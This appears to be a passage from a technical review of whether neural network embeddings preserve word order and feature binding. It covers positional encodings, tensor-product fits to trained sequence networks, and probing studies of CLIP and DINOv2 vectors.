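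Some positional information is present before any training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) probed a causal transformer with random weights and random input vectors. The probe could still estimate positions, and did so more accurately when the transformer had more layers. The vectors the transformer computes must therefore differ systematically by position because of the architecture alone.

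A causal model can also compute exact positions. If every text starts with a special token, a first-layer head that attends equally to all available tokens gives that special token a weight of 1 at the first position, ½ at the second, ⅓ at the third and so on. The next layer can use this weight to identify each token's position. This is consistent with the one-layer collision, because the full stop is at the same position in both sentences. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) cites a 2023 proof that the first layer can reconstruct positions perfectly.

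The same paper found that models with explicit position information still trained better. Its explanation is that the gradients that train attention to favour particular positions are much smaller in models with only the mask, especially in deeper layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger gap than the nearly equal perplexities Haviv and colleagues found. On its synthetic tasks, transformers without position information scored close to zero, but became competitive after the addition of small layers that mix each token with its neighbours. Haviv and colleagues' models may have lost so little because much ordinary text is predictable from rough order.

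### Position encodings

Most transformers receive position information explicitly. Absolute encodings add a position vector to each word vector before the first layer. This lets attention distinguish word orders because it multiplies the resulting vectors together, whereas a plain sum of them would be the same for every order. For example, if the query comes from "cat" plus the vector for first place, and the key from "chase" plus the vector for second place, their inner product contains terms that combine a word with a position. The output for "cat" can then differ between first and third place, and the change can be different for "dog".

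Relative encodings instead change the attention weights according to the distance between tokens. ALiBi, for example, subtracts an amount proportional to the distance from each score before the exponential. Suppose that each step back halves the weight and that the scores are otherwise equal. In "cat chase dog .", the attention weights at the full stop are then 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. With the same word vectors as before, the output there is (1/15, 4/15, 2/15), while "dog chase cat ." gives (4/15, 1/15, 2/15), so one layer is enough to distinguish the two orders.

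A network without a mask can fail to distinguish a sentence from its reverse if it encodes how far apart words are but not which comes first. "Dog chase cat" is "cat chase dog" backwards, and reversing a sentence preserves the distance between every pair of words. If the network's weights depend only on the words and these distances, each word gets the same output in both sentences, so the average output is also the same.

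According to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), most open language models since 2022 use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has no position encodings. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka writes that, as far as he knows, it is the first frontier-level model to omit them throughout. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 use a gated form of linear attention. SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, describes the recurrence in these layers as the model's implicit source of position information.

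*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) explains how that information can reach the other layers. Its main example is a layer in which each token attends only to the last w tokens. If the attention is uniform, the layer's output is a moving average. With w = 64, neighbouring outputs share 63 of their 64 terms, outputs 32 places apart share half, and outputs more than 63 places apart share none. Nearby tokens therefore have similar vectors, and a later attention layer can use similarity as a measure of distance.

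A causal mask alone gives each position an average over all the text so far, and this average changes less from one position to the next as the text gets longer. At position 1,000, it shares 99 per cent of its terms with the average ten positions earlier. Dawes and colleagues trained models of up to 350 million parameters and found the predicted pattern in those with local layers. The pattern was present before training and became stronger during it. They also found it in models with the type of gated layer that Kimi K3 uses, though they did not test Kimi K3.

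### Averaging the outputs

A common way to get one vector for a sentence is to average a transformer's outputs h₁ to hₙ over all the tokens. This average can depend on word order, even though it is a sum divided by n and shuffling the outputs would not change it. In a network with a causal mask or position encodings, exchanging two words usually produces different outputs, not just the same ones in a different order.

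The role-specific contribution φ(f, r) has become φ(f, r, s), where s is the whole sentence. "Chase" can contribute information about its subject, and "cat" can contribute information about being chased. In the causal example, the average of the layer 1 outputs is (25/48, 7/48, 13/48) for "cat chase dog ." and (7/48, 25/48, 13/48) for "dog chase cat .". These averages equal the full stop's outputs in layer 2. So one causal layer is enough to distinguish the two orders if we average over all the tokens, but not if we take only the final token's output.

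The argument therefore applies to averages of fixed word vectors, such as those that Adi and colleagues tested, but not automatically to averages of transformer outputs. Researchers have to measure whether a particular embedding model's average preserves roles.

### One vector or many

In a transformer, later tokens can attend to the vector of any earlier token, so the model doesn't have to rely on one pooled vector.

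Feature binding is much easier with several vectors, because each object can have its own vector containing only that object's features. Let the coordinates stand for red, blue, square and circle. A red square and a blue circle give {(1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1)}, while a red circle and a blue square give {(1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0)}. The two sets differ, even though each vector is a plain sum of role-independent features and the vectors are in no particular order. They become equal only if we add up the vectors in each set, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1) for both.

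If each word has its own vector, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both give the set {cat, chase, dog}. Some marker has to show which animal is the agent, but it can be much simpler than in a pooled vector. With the role vectors from the earlier example, the nouns in "cats chase dogs" are (4, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1), and those in "dogs chase cats" are (3, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 1). The two sets are different, although both add up to (4, 4, 1). Adding a role or position vector to each word's vector can therefore work when the vectors are kept as a set, even though it fails when they are summed.

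A relation between two tokens might also not be visible in either token's vector alone. Wattenberg and Viégas describe linear relational embedding, in which two tokens stand in a given relation if one vector is approximately a fixed linear function of the other, tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b. The matrix A and the vector b are specific to the relation, not to either token, so a readout has to compare the two tokens to find out whether the relation holds. A researcher who catalogues features one token at a time could miss the relation, even with a perfect catalogue.

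A language model still predicts each next token from the latest token's vector alone, but that vector doesn't need to contain everything about who did what. If the text continues with a question about who was chased, the new tokens can attend to the earlier ones and retrieve the answer. A collision in one token's vector makes the whole network fail only if no other vector it can access preserves the difference. Image models can likewise keep a vector for each region of a picture alongside a summary of the whole.

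In the table below, "usually" means that the two sentences get different vectors for most choices of weights, though special choices can make the vectors equal.

| Architecture and what we read from it | Does it escape? | Which step decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of φ(word) | No | Each term depends on the word alone |
| Sum of φ(word, position) | Yes, with a suitable φ | φ combines word and position before the sum |
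| Linear recurrence with W = I, including one layer of linear attention | No | The state is a plain sum |
| Linear recurrence with another W | Usually | The network multiplies earlier words by W more often |
| Unmasked attention without positions, average output | No | Outputs move with their words but don't change |
| One causal layer without positions, final full stop | No | The full stop attends to the same set in both sentences |
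| Two or more causal layers without positions, final full stop | Usually | Outputs of the first layer depend on which words came before |
| Attention with position encodings, average or final output | Usually | Position affects the attention weights, and sometimes the values, before pooling |
| A set with one vector per object | Yes for feature binding, but roles need a marker | The network never adds the objects together |

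## Experiments with networks trained from scratch

A network whose architecture can keep track of order won't necessarily do so. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its performance on a task, so the code the network learns may depend on whether the task requires tracking order. McCoy and colleagues tested this by training small networks on lists of letters.

Three of their tasks depend on the order of the letters. Given the list Q M Z V R, a network has to copy it, reverse it, or interleave it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end (Q R M V Z). Each list has one to six letters, which may repeat, and each network trained on 50,000 lists. An encoder turns the list into one or more vectors, and a decoder produces the answer from those vectors alone.

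McCoy and colleagues compared four architectures. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes in all the letters at once, each in its own slot. A gated recurrent network processes them one at a time. Both pass a single vector to the decoder. A standard Transformer passes on one vector per letter, while a "bottleneck" Transformer passes on only the vector at the first letter's position, so that vector has to represent the whole list. They trained ten copies of each architecture on each task, and all of them were almost perfectly accurate on new lists.

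For the three architectures with a single vector, this success already rules out a sum of role-independent features. There are about 309 million lists of six letters but 736,281 different multisets, so a network using such a code could get at most about one list in 420 right. The experiments were needed to find out which code the networks had learned instead.

### Replacing the encoder with a formula

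The method, called DISCOVER, starts from a hypothesis about roles. It then fits a tensor product representation followed by a linear transformation:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

Here each f is the vector for a letter and each r is the vector for its role. Both have 20 entries, so the sum has 400 entries, which W compresses to the 64 the network uses. McCoy and colleagues adjusted the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until E was as close as possible to the encoder's output. They then removed the encoder, gave E to the original decoder without retraining it, and counted how often the whole output list was right.

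They tried five hypotheses about roles:

| Hypothesis | Roles in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Q is first, M second, Z third, C fourth | 6 |
| Right to left | C is last, Z second to last, and so on | 6 |
| Both directions | Q is first and fourth to last, and so on | 21 |
| Neighbours | M is between Q and Z, and so on | 729 |
| Order-free | All letters have the same role | 1 |

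On average, the formula with roles from both directions was right more than 99 per cent of the time in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3 per cent of the time in the other, the bottleneck Transformer trained to reverse lists. The order-free formula did poorly in all 12.

The contrast was sharp in an earlier version of the experiment. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained recurrent networks on lists of up to six digits. One task was to sort the digits into ascending order, so the correct output didn't depend on the order of the input. The table gives the share of lists the decoder got right with each formula.

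| Task | Left to right | Right to left | Both directions | Neighbours | Order-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Having many adjustable numbers does not guarantee that a formula will fit. The neighbour formula has 729 roles and did worse on the letter lists than the formula with 21. The left-to-right and right-to-left formulas have the same number of roles, but their scores often differ widely. Each formula also imposes strict constraints. With left-to-right roles, for example, the code for Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, must equal the code for V M Z. A network's vectors could easily violate this. In 2018, none of the formulas worked well for recurrent networks that read and wrote lists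 in both directions, though those networks were also worse at copying, with an accuracy of 83 per cent.

The neighbour formula also gives some different lists the same sum, even though its features are role-specific. For example, A A B A A A and A A A B A A contain the same letters with the same neighbours, so their sums are equal. Such pairs are probably too rare to explain the formula's low scores.

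### Networks that learn to sort

As a control, McCoy and colleagues trained the same four architectures to sort letters alphabetically, so that Q M Z V R becomes M Q R V Z. In this task, every arrangement of the same letters has the same correct output, so a code that discards order could in principle score 100 per cent.

The MLPs sorted 97.3 per cent of new lists correctly, and the other architectures more than 99 per cent. This time the order-free formula was at least a reasonable substitute for the encoder in all four architectures. In the 2018 figures, the order-free score rises from 0.00 on the other tasks to 0.89 on sorting, only 0.03 below the best formula. The architecture is the same, so the task must account for the difference. A recurrent network that can learn to store order seems to rely on order very little when it doesn't help with the task.

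The sorting networks may still store some information about the order of the letters, because for most architectures the formula with roles from both directions did better than the order-free one. This isn't very surprising, since the letters enter a recurrent network one after another and an MLP through separate slots, so their order will affect the vector unless training removes the effect. Removing it would do little to improve sorting, because the decoder can ignore whatever order is left. The replacement test can also miss order information, because the order-free formula would still pass if the encoder recorded the order in a part of the vector that the decoder never used. The control is therefore better evidence about what the decoder relies on than about everything the encoder keeps.

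McCoy and colleagues also tried giving each letter a role according to its alphabetical rank in the list. This formula did best for the MLPs, at 97.9 per cent, and for the standard Transformers, at 87.1 per cent. In any arrangement of Q M Z C, C ranks first and M second, so the formula gives the same sum for every arrangement. But its features still depend on role, because Q ranks third in this list and first in Q Z. So a code can be permutation-invariant without being the additive code in the argument. For the other two architectures, the neighbour formula, which depends on order, did best. No formula matched the standard Transformers closely, so their code for sorting may be less regular or may use roles that nobody tried.

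### What a good fit leaves open

A successful replacement shows that the formula contains everything the decoder needs, but the formula may contain more than the network does. If a network used only left-to-right roles, a formula with roles for both directions could still fit it perfectly, with its right-to-left part unused. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to show that some tensor product fits, not to identify the exact roles.

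The fit also doesn't show which kind of position code a network uses. The recurrent networks for letter lists had 64 units, and Csordás and colleagues found that networks with 64 units stored position in the magnitude of each symbol's contribution. A tensor product can reproduce that code with a role vector that has one entry. In networks with 256 units, they found a third kind of code. Edits that assumed separate directions for each position worked 18 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for edits that assumed separate directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They suggest that pairs are convenient because the decoder receives its own last output as its next input, so it can find a stored pair that begins with that symbol and output the other member.

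The code a network learns seems to depend heavily on what its decoder can use to produce the answer. When Csordás and colleagues trained small networks without feeding the output back in, the networks did use separate directions for each position. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues combined three kinds of encoder with three kinds of decoder and found that the decoder largely determined which roles fitted best.

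Telling systematic codes from memorised ones is harder, because the formula can also imitate a code with an unrelated vector for every pair of letter and position. McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the formula without lists containing any of the pairs A in first place, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth, then tested it on lists that did contain them. If the network's vector for "A in first place" were unrelated to its vectors for A elsewhere and for other letters in first place, the formula would have no basis for predicting it. The decoder could then at best place the familiar letters and guess the arrangement of the rest, and with four unfamiliar pairs it would be right one time in 24.

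With several unfamiliar pairs, the formula did far better than this in every combination except the standard Transformer trained to interleave. To check the test itself, McCoy and colleagues built two untrained encoders with random weights. One computed tensor products, and the other added up unrelated vectors, one for each pair of letter and position. Decoders learned to copy lists almost perfectly from either, so the unsystematic code is usable. The formula fitted both encoders when it had seen all the pairs, but with unfamiliar pairs it fitted only the tensor product encoder.

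The fitting procedure sometimes failed to find the systematic solution on its own. For the bottleneck Transformer that interleaved lists, the formula was right 54 per cent of the time on lists with two unfamiliar pairs, where guessing would give 50. Its accuracy rose to 97 per cent after McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the letter and role vectors to use fewer dimensions. The formulas for the two artificial encoders were fitted with the same kind of penalty, and it didn't make the unsystematic code look systematic.

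This test withheld pairs only from the formula. The networks had trained on lists with A in first place, so the result doesn't show that they could handle a letter in a position where it never appeared during training.

Editing the vectors tests more directly whether the decoder uses the parts of the sum. Suppose a network has encoded W X C to reverse it. Subtracting the formula's vector for "C in last place" and adding its vector for "D in last place" should make the decoder output D X W instead of C X W. Such edits worked almost every time in all three architectures with a single vector.

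In all of these experiments, people chose the candidate roles, which is easy for a list of six letters but much harder for ordinary text. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* analyzed a recurrent network with a method that finds the roles automatically. The network was trained on SCAN, which involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The resulting formula closely approximated the network's vectors, and edits based on it changed the output as predicted. However, SCAN is a small artificial language whose rules were written in advance by its designers.

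### Scenes with two objects

Uselis and colleagues studied feature binding with networks modelled on CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching images with captions. One transformer encodes a scene of one or two objects as a single vector with 512 entries. Another encodes a query, which is either a single property such as "red" or a whole object such as "red square". Training makes the scene and query vectors point in more similar directions when the query is true of the scene than when it isn't. The scenes in the main experiments are sequences of symbols, not pictures, so "red" and "square" stand for arbitrary values of two properties.

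The training penalises order-free codes directly. For a scene with a red square and a blue circle, the false queries can include "red circle" and "blue square". The test uses the same kind of swap, requiring the objects in the scene to score higher than the objects formed by exchanging their properties. A sum of role-independent features can't pass the test on both this scene and the one with the properties swapped.

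Uselis and colleagues also varied the share of possible objects that appeared in training, from 10 to 90 per cent, and built the test scenes entirely from the remaining objects. For example, a network might train on red circles and blue squares, then be tested on red squares. With 400 possible objects, the networks had to train on about half of them to recognise new ones reliably. With 2,500, about 30 per cent was enough. With 125,000, recognition was below chance at 30 per cent and nearly perfect at 40.

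The required share is therefore smaller in the larger collections, but the required number of objects rises from about 200 to 750 and then to between 37,500 and 50,000. A network still trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible scenes, about 51 million at the standard settings, while 125,000 objects can form more than 15 billion ordered pairs.

The networks needed much less variety in training to recognise single properties in new objects than to recognise combinations of properties. When trained on too few objects, they could tell that a scene contained something red and something square, but often couldn't tell whether it contained a red square. Penalising wrong combinations didn't produce a general code for objects unless the networks also saw enough different combinations.

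### Why the successful formulas multiply

To describe what the networks had learned, Uselis and colleagues fitted formulas that predict a scene's vector from its properties. They then applied linear readouts, trained on the network's real scene vectors, to the predictions for unseen objects. For a red square followed by a blue circle, the additive formula is

u(red) + u(square) + u(blue) + u(circle)

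A second formula adds a product for each object, where ∘ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and the subscript shows which object comes first:

p₁(red) ∘ p₁(square) + p₂(blue) ∘ p₂(circle)

The third adds a single product of all four vectors instead:

p₁(red) ∘ p₁(square) ∘ p₂(blue) ∘ p₂(circle)

The additive formula could not identify the objects, because it makes the same prediction for a red circle followed by a blue square as for a different arrangement of the same features. The formulas with products succeeded on objects left out of the fitting, which is the more informative result. The single product of all four vectors did best, especially when there were many possible objects.

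That formula can separate the two scenes only because "square" has one vector when it belongs to the first object and another when it belongs to the second. Multiplication alone wouldn't be enough, because an entry-by-entry product, like a sum, doesn't depend on the order of its factors. If p₁ and p₂ were the same, the product of all four would be identical for the two scenes.

An additive formula with separate vectors for the first and second objects could avoid the collision, but a linear readout still couldn't identify the objects. Let D be the readout's score for "red square" minus its score for "red circle". D should be positive for a red square and a blue circle in either order, and negative for a red circle and a blue square in either order. Together, the two orderings of the first scene use the same eight features as the two orderings of the second: red, blue, square and circle, each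 once in first place and once in second. With an additive code, D must therefore have the same total over the two orderings of each scene, but a correct readout would need a positive total for the first scene and a negative total for the second.

This matters for the networks as well as the formulas. The networks compare a scene with a query by the angle between their vectors, which ranks the queries for a given scene as a linear readout would. Their scene vectors therefore need some interaction between the properties of an object, although the argument doesn't show that the interaction has to be a product. A code that the permutation argument doesn't rule out can still be useless to a network with such a simple readout.

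Uselis and colleagues next fitted the formula with the single product to about 500 networks trained with different settings, using half of the possible objects each time. The better a network recognised unseen objects, the better the formula predicted its vectors, though this correlation was somewhat weaker with 125,000 objects. We should expect some correlation whatever the networks do internally, because no formula fitted to other objects will predict a network's vectors for unseen objects if those vectors are erratic. The correlation is therefore evidence that networks which generalise have a regular code, but weaker evidence that the code works by multiplication.

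A less specific test supports the same conclusion. Small neural networks with one hidden layer could also learn to predict the scene vectors from lists of properties, including the vectors for unseen objects. The advantage of larger networks grew with the number of possible objects, so the code became somewhat more complicated.

Both results held when Uselis and colleagues trained the scene encoder on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, even with speckled noise and overlapping squares. These pictures are much simpler than photographs, and Uselis and colleagues say they know of no real-world dataset that contains every combination of properties their method needs. When they fitted the single-product formula to pretrained CLIP's image vectors, they could use it to identify the properties in a scene but almost never the objects.

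## Measurements of single-vector image and text embeddings

An embedding model turns an image or a text into a single vector, so that software can compare items by comparing their vectors. Few practical systems come closer to the setting of the permutation argument, because one vector represents a whole scene and the comparison is an inner product. The best-known embedding model is OpenAI's CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and captions, and scales their vectors to length one before comparing them.

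OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of image–caption pairs from the web. The encoders learned to score each image higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. A batch that contains "a red cube and a blue sphere" will almost never also contain "a blue cube and a red sphere", so the encoders could do well in training by encoding only which objects and attributes are present.

### The bag-of-words result

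In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP could choose the correct caption for a photograph from two that contain the same words. In 28,748 cases the captions swap attributes, so that a cat described as crouched and a door described as open become an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP scored the correct caption higher in 62 per cent of these cases, where guessing would give 50. In another 23,937 cases the captions reverse a relation, as in a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse, and CLIP was right 63 per cent of the time.

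Standard tests, in which a model has to find the caption for an image among thousands of others, had not exposed the weakness. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in these tests, most models lost little accuracy. The content words are usually enough to identify the right caption. CLIP is trained on a similar matching task, so they argued that its training did little to make the encoders represent arrangement. They then trained CLIP further on batches that included captions with swapped words and images similar to the right one. Accuracy rose from 63 to 81 per cent on relations and from 62 to 71 per cent on attributes, with no substantial loss on ordinary tasks.

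The results don't fit a text encoder that completely ignores word order, even though the name "bag of words" stuck. Such an encoder would give both captions identical vectors and score about 50 per cent. With nearly 24,000 cases, 63 per cent is too far from that to be sampling error. Flava, another model tested, scored 25 per cent on relations, which is just as incompatible with identical vectors. CLIP also had to pick the original caption from five orderings of the same words. It succeeded 46 per cent of the time with one collection of captions and 59 per cent with another, against 20 per cent for guessing.

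CLIP could achieve some of these successes by giving sensible English higher scores, whatever the picture shows. Most people would reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. The scores therefore show that CLIP's text vectors depend on word order, but they show much less about its image vectors.

### Binding within images and within captions

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) uses computer-generated scenes of two objects to study the encoders separately. The CLEVR scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and the PUG:SPARE scenes contain realistic animals in eight unrealistic colours. Given the right caption and one with the colours swapped, CLIP chose the right one 58 per cent of the time on the CLEVR test scenes and 50 per cent on PUG:SPARE.

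They then trained linear probes on one encoder's vectors at a time. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, for example, and another the colour of the sphere. The test scenes contained pairs of coloured objects that had not appeared together in training. The probes were right 96 per cent of the time on CLEVR and 95 per cent on PUG:SPARE with image vectors, and essentially every time with caption vectors.

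Koishigarina and colleagues compare these scores with the 12 per cent expected from guessing among eight colours, but that baseline is too low for this question. A code that recorded the colours and shapes without their pairing would narrow the choice to two colours. Guessing between them would give 50 per cent on PUG:SPARE and about 56 per cent on CLEVR, where the two objects have the same colour in an eighth of the combinations. The probes scored far above both figures.

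Koishigarina and colleagues also trained control encoders, which they treat as bag-of-words models, to recognise which colours were present without having to link them to shapes. Probes on these encoders' CLEVR vectors reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for captions. A true bag-of-words model could not reach 85 per cent, so the encoders must have kept some of the pairing between colours and shapes although the task didn't require it, much as the sorting networks in the previous section may have kept some order.

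The success of linear probes also rules out a code that adds up features tagged with a place, such as "red on the left" and "lion on the left". A red lion with a blue elephant and a blue lion with a red elephant, each in both left–right arrangements, make four scenes. A linear readout of such a code can get the lion's colour right in at most three of them, or 75 per cent, by the argument about two orderings in the previous section. Linear probes on CLIP's vectors reach 95 per cent, so the vectors must contain some interaction between an animal and its colour.

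Another of their experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. Each picture contained green spheres and red cubes, and some also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier could detect the red sphere from CLIP's image vector more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects. This would be impossible with a code that records only which features are present, but possible with a sum that adds "red" once for every red object, because the number of red objects then exceeds the number of cubes by one.

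### How two vectors can encode a pairing and fail to match

CLIP can fail to match a picture to the right caption even if both its encoders record perfectly which colour goes with which shape, because each encoder may record the pairing in a direction that the other doesn't use. For example, suppose the picture is compared with the right caption and with one that swaps the colours. The first coordinate of each vector holds what the two captions have in common, the image encoder marks the pairing in the second coordinate, and the text encoder marks it in the third. The picture then has the vector (3, 1, 0), the right caption has (3, 0, 1), and the caption with the colours swapped has (3, 0, −1). The picture's inner product with either caption is 9, so comparing inner products doesn't identify the right one.

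A matrix that moves the third coordinate of the caption vectors to the second place would solve the problem. The captions become (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), with scores of 10 and 8. Koishigarina and colleagues tried this on CLIP by keeping both encoders unchanged and training a single matrix A, which multiplies the caption vector before the comparison. On scenes with new pairs of objects, accuracy rose from 58 to 95 per cent on CLEVR and from 50 to 94 per cent on PUG:SPARE.

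Applying the matrix also raised the cosine similarity between the weights of the image and caption probes for CLEVR from 0.20 to 0.75. A failed match between an image and a caption is therefore poor evidence that either vector is an order-free code.

The gains were smaller with photographs. After training on ordinary captions and scrambled versions of them, the matrix raised accuracy on the benchmark of Yuksekgonul and colleagues from 63 to 82 per cent for relations, but only from 63 to 69 per cent for attributes. Without the scrambled captions in training, it didn't improve accuracy on relations. The matrix also lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet photographs from 56 to 46 per cent.

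The matrix didn't learn a general rule for combining colours with shapes. The CLEVR test withheld pairs of objects, but every coloured shape had appeared in training. On a harder version that withheld some coloured shapes altogether, such as every brown cube, the matrix was right 1.29 per cent of the time.

### Binding information in DINOv2's summary vector

Huang and colleagues measured the binding information in vectors for scenes with 18 objects, a harder case than scenes with two. Binding information, defined earlier as I(O; Z | F), is the information a representation Z adds about the objects present (O) once the features present (F) are known.

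Their ColorShape images use eight colours and eight shapes, which make 64 possible objects. For each image they choose six colours and six shapes at random, then place 18 different objects that between them use all twelve features. Knowing the twelve features still leaves about 8 billion possible sets of objects, so H(O | F) is 32.9 bits.

To estimate how many of these bits a vector supplies, they train one probe for each possible object. Each probe receives the vector and the true answers for objects earlier in a fixed list, then predicts whether its own object is in the picture. The total prediction loss, in bits, estimates the remaining uncertainty about the objects. They do the same for the features and subtract the information about features from the information about objects.

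The probe was applied to DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without captions. For each image, DINOv2 produces a vector for each small patch, called a spatial token, and one summary token for the whole image. For the spatial tokens, the probe first uses attention to choose which ones to average.

| Vectors read | Probe for objects | Information about objects (bits) | Beyond features (bits) | Share of the 32.9 bits |
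|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

If the summary token were a role-independent sum that recorded only which features were present, it would depend only on F. Its binding information would then be zero for any probe, so the large gain from quadratic and deep probes rules out that code.

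A score of 42.4 per cent is compatible with a role-independent code if the code keeps counts, as a sum does when it adds "red" once for every red object. By a rough calculation, the totals for the six colours and six shapes contain about 20 of the 32.9 bits, more than any probe read from the summary token.

The low linear score is better evidence against a counting sum. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, a linear readout can recover every total from the sum. It can then estimate how many red objects, for example, are still to come by subtracting those already listed from the total. A linear probe should therefore have gained much more than 5.7 bits. It did only moderately well even at detecting which features were present, removing 70 per cent of the baseline errors compared with 90 per cent for the quadratic probe. In crowded scenes, DINOv2's summary token doesn't look like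 a clean sum of feature vectors, with or without counts.

The 0.8 per cent figure somewhat exaggerates the failure of linear probes, because Huang and colleagues subtracted the feature information that a quadratic probe had found. If both quantities are measured with linear probes, the losses imply a share of about 9 per cent, which is still far below 37.9 per cent.

### What a quadratic probe can do

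A quadratic probe can multiply pairs of coordinates as well as add them, which helps whenever the agreement between two parts of a vector encodes the pairing. Suppose a code has separate features for each colour and each shape on the left and on the right. If a red square is on the left and a blue circle is on the right, the (left, right) values are (1, 0) for "red", (1, 0) for "square" and (0, 1) for "circle". The inner product of red and square is 1, so there is a red square. The inner product of red and circle is 0, so there is no red circle. If the square and the circle swap places but the colours don't move, the two inner products swap values.

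Huang and colleagues tested a probe of this form. It projects the summary token once for the colour and once for the shape, then takes the inner product of the two projections. All red objects share the same red projection, and all squares share the same square projection, so the probe has about a sixth as many parameters as the ordinary quadratic probes. Its loss was only 2.4 bits higher than theirs (24.4 versus 22.0), so much of the object information in the token follows a regular pattern across colours and shapes.

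Place tags would explain this pattern, but other codes could produce it too. The linear probes on two-object scenes show that CLIP's code can't consist only of place tags.

CLIP's image vectors also become harder to decode with a linear probe as scenes contain more objects. When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of CLEVR objects from two to ten, their image probes' accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to around 60, while their caption probes stayed above 80 per cent. The scoring also became stricter, because a probe had to predict every colour when a shape occurred more than once. A linear probe that succeeds on simple scenes can therefore miss most of the binding information in complicated ones.

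Feature binding is easier to preserve in the spatial tokens than in the summary token. A patch usually covers one object or none, and separate vectors for separate objects preserve binding even if each vector is a plain sum. When an object was present, the attention probe nearly always gave its highest weight to a patch on that object. We therefore can't infer from the 94.1 per cent whether the code within each token is additive.

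For a variant of ColorShape with seven colours and seven shapes, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the spatial tokens. The share of binding information was 41.8 per cent for DINOv2, 47.7 per cent for a version of CLIP that takes images 224 pixels wide, and 56.4 per cent for a version of the same CLIP model that takes images 336 pixels wide. Some of the binding information may therefore be missing because the image resolution was too low, and not because a sum ignores order.

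### Variance explained by sums of concepts

Uselis and colleagues measured how close CLIP's vectors come to being sums of concept vectors. They estimated a vector for each concept, such as "red", by averaging CLIP's vectors for all the scenes that contain it. They then added up the concept vectors for each two-object scene and calculated how much of the variance in CLIP's vectors these sums explained.

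For captions, a single average for each concept explained 83 per cent of the variance, and separate averages for the first and second object explained 84 per cent. For PUG:SPARE images, a single average for each concept explained only 30 per cent, while separate averages for each position explained 71 per cent. Of the two image figures, only the 30 per cent measures the role-independent code that the permutation argument is about, because the code that explained 71 per cent has features that depend on position.

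Even a high share of explained variance wouldn't show that a code is order-free. Suppose all but one of a vector's coordinates form a plain sum of concepts, with a total variance of 0.99. The last coordinate is 0.1 when red goes with the cube and −0.1 when red goes with the sphere, so its variance is 0.01. The plain sum explains 99 per cent of the variance, yet the last coordinate alone identifies the pairing every time. The permutation argument requires the difference between the two pairings to be exactly zero, and a high share of explained variance shows only that it is small.

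Uselis and colleagues checked this by subtracting the concept sum from each scene's vector and training new linear probes on the remainder. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which a probe ranked every concept or object present above every one absent.

| Encoder | Concepts before | Concepts after | Objects before | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP captions | 100 | 6 | 100 | 99 |
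| CLIP images | 94 | 5 | 96 | 85 |
| Untrained, captions | 94 | 2 | 60 | 26 |
| Untrained, images | 76 | 6 | 71 | 66 |

Another run on the same kind of images gave lower figures for CLIP, with object accuracy falling from 88 to 73 per cent, but showed the same pattern. Subtracting vectors for randomly reassigned concepts instead left the probes with most of their accuracy.

Two scenes that differ only in which colour goes with which shape show why this result makes sense. With one average per concept, both scenes have the same concept sum, so subtracting it leaves the difference between their embeddings unchanged. If the code were exactly order-free, the two embeddings would be identical.

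Object accuracy can be 99 per cent when concept accuracy is 6 because the probe is linear. Subtracting the averages leaves scenes with and without something red centred on nearly the same point, so a weighted sum of the coordinates does little to separate them. A nonlinear readout could identify the objects first and infer the concepts from them, since a scene with a red cube must contain something red.

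An interaction between colour and shape can come from the architecture alone, so finding one in CLIP's vectors does not establish that CLIP learned it. A transformer with random weights already mixes the parts of an image nonlinearly, and its vectors preserved object identity in 66 per cent of scenes after the subtraction. Training seems to make the interaction easier to read.

### Sums of objects

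The sums fit better with one vector per object than with one per concept. Averages for whole objects, such as "red cube", explained 90 to 92 per cent of the variance for captions and 75 to 84 per cent for PUG:SPARE images. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted these object vectors, the probes could hardly identify objects or concepts. CLIP's vectors come fairly close to an additive code whose features are whole objects, and the permutation argument does not rule out such a code.

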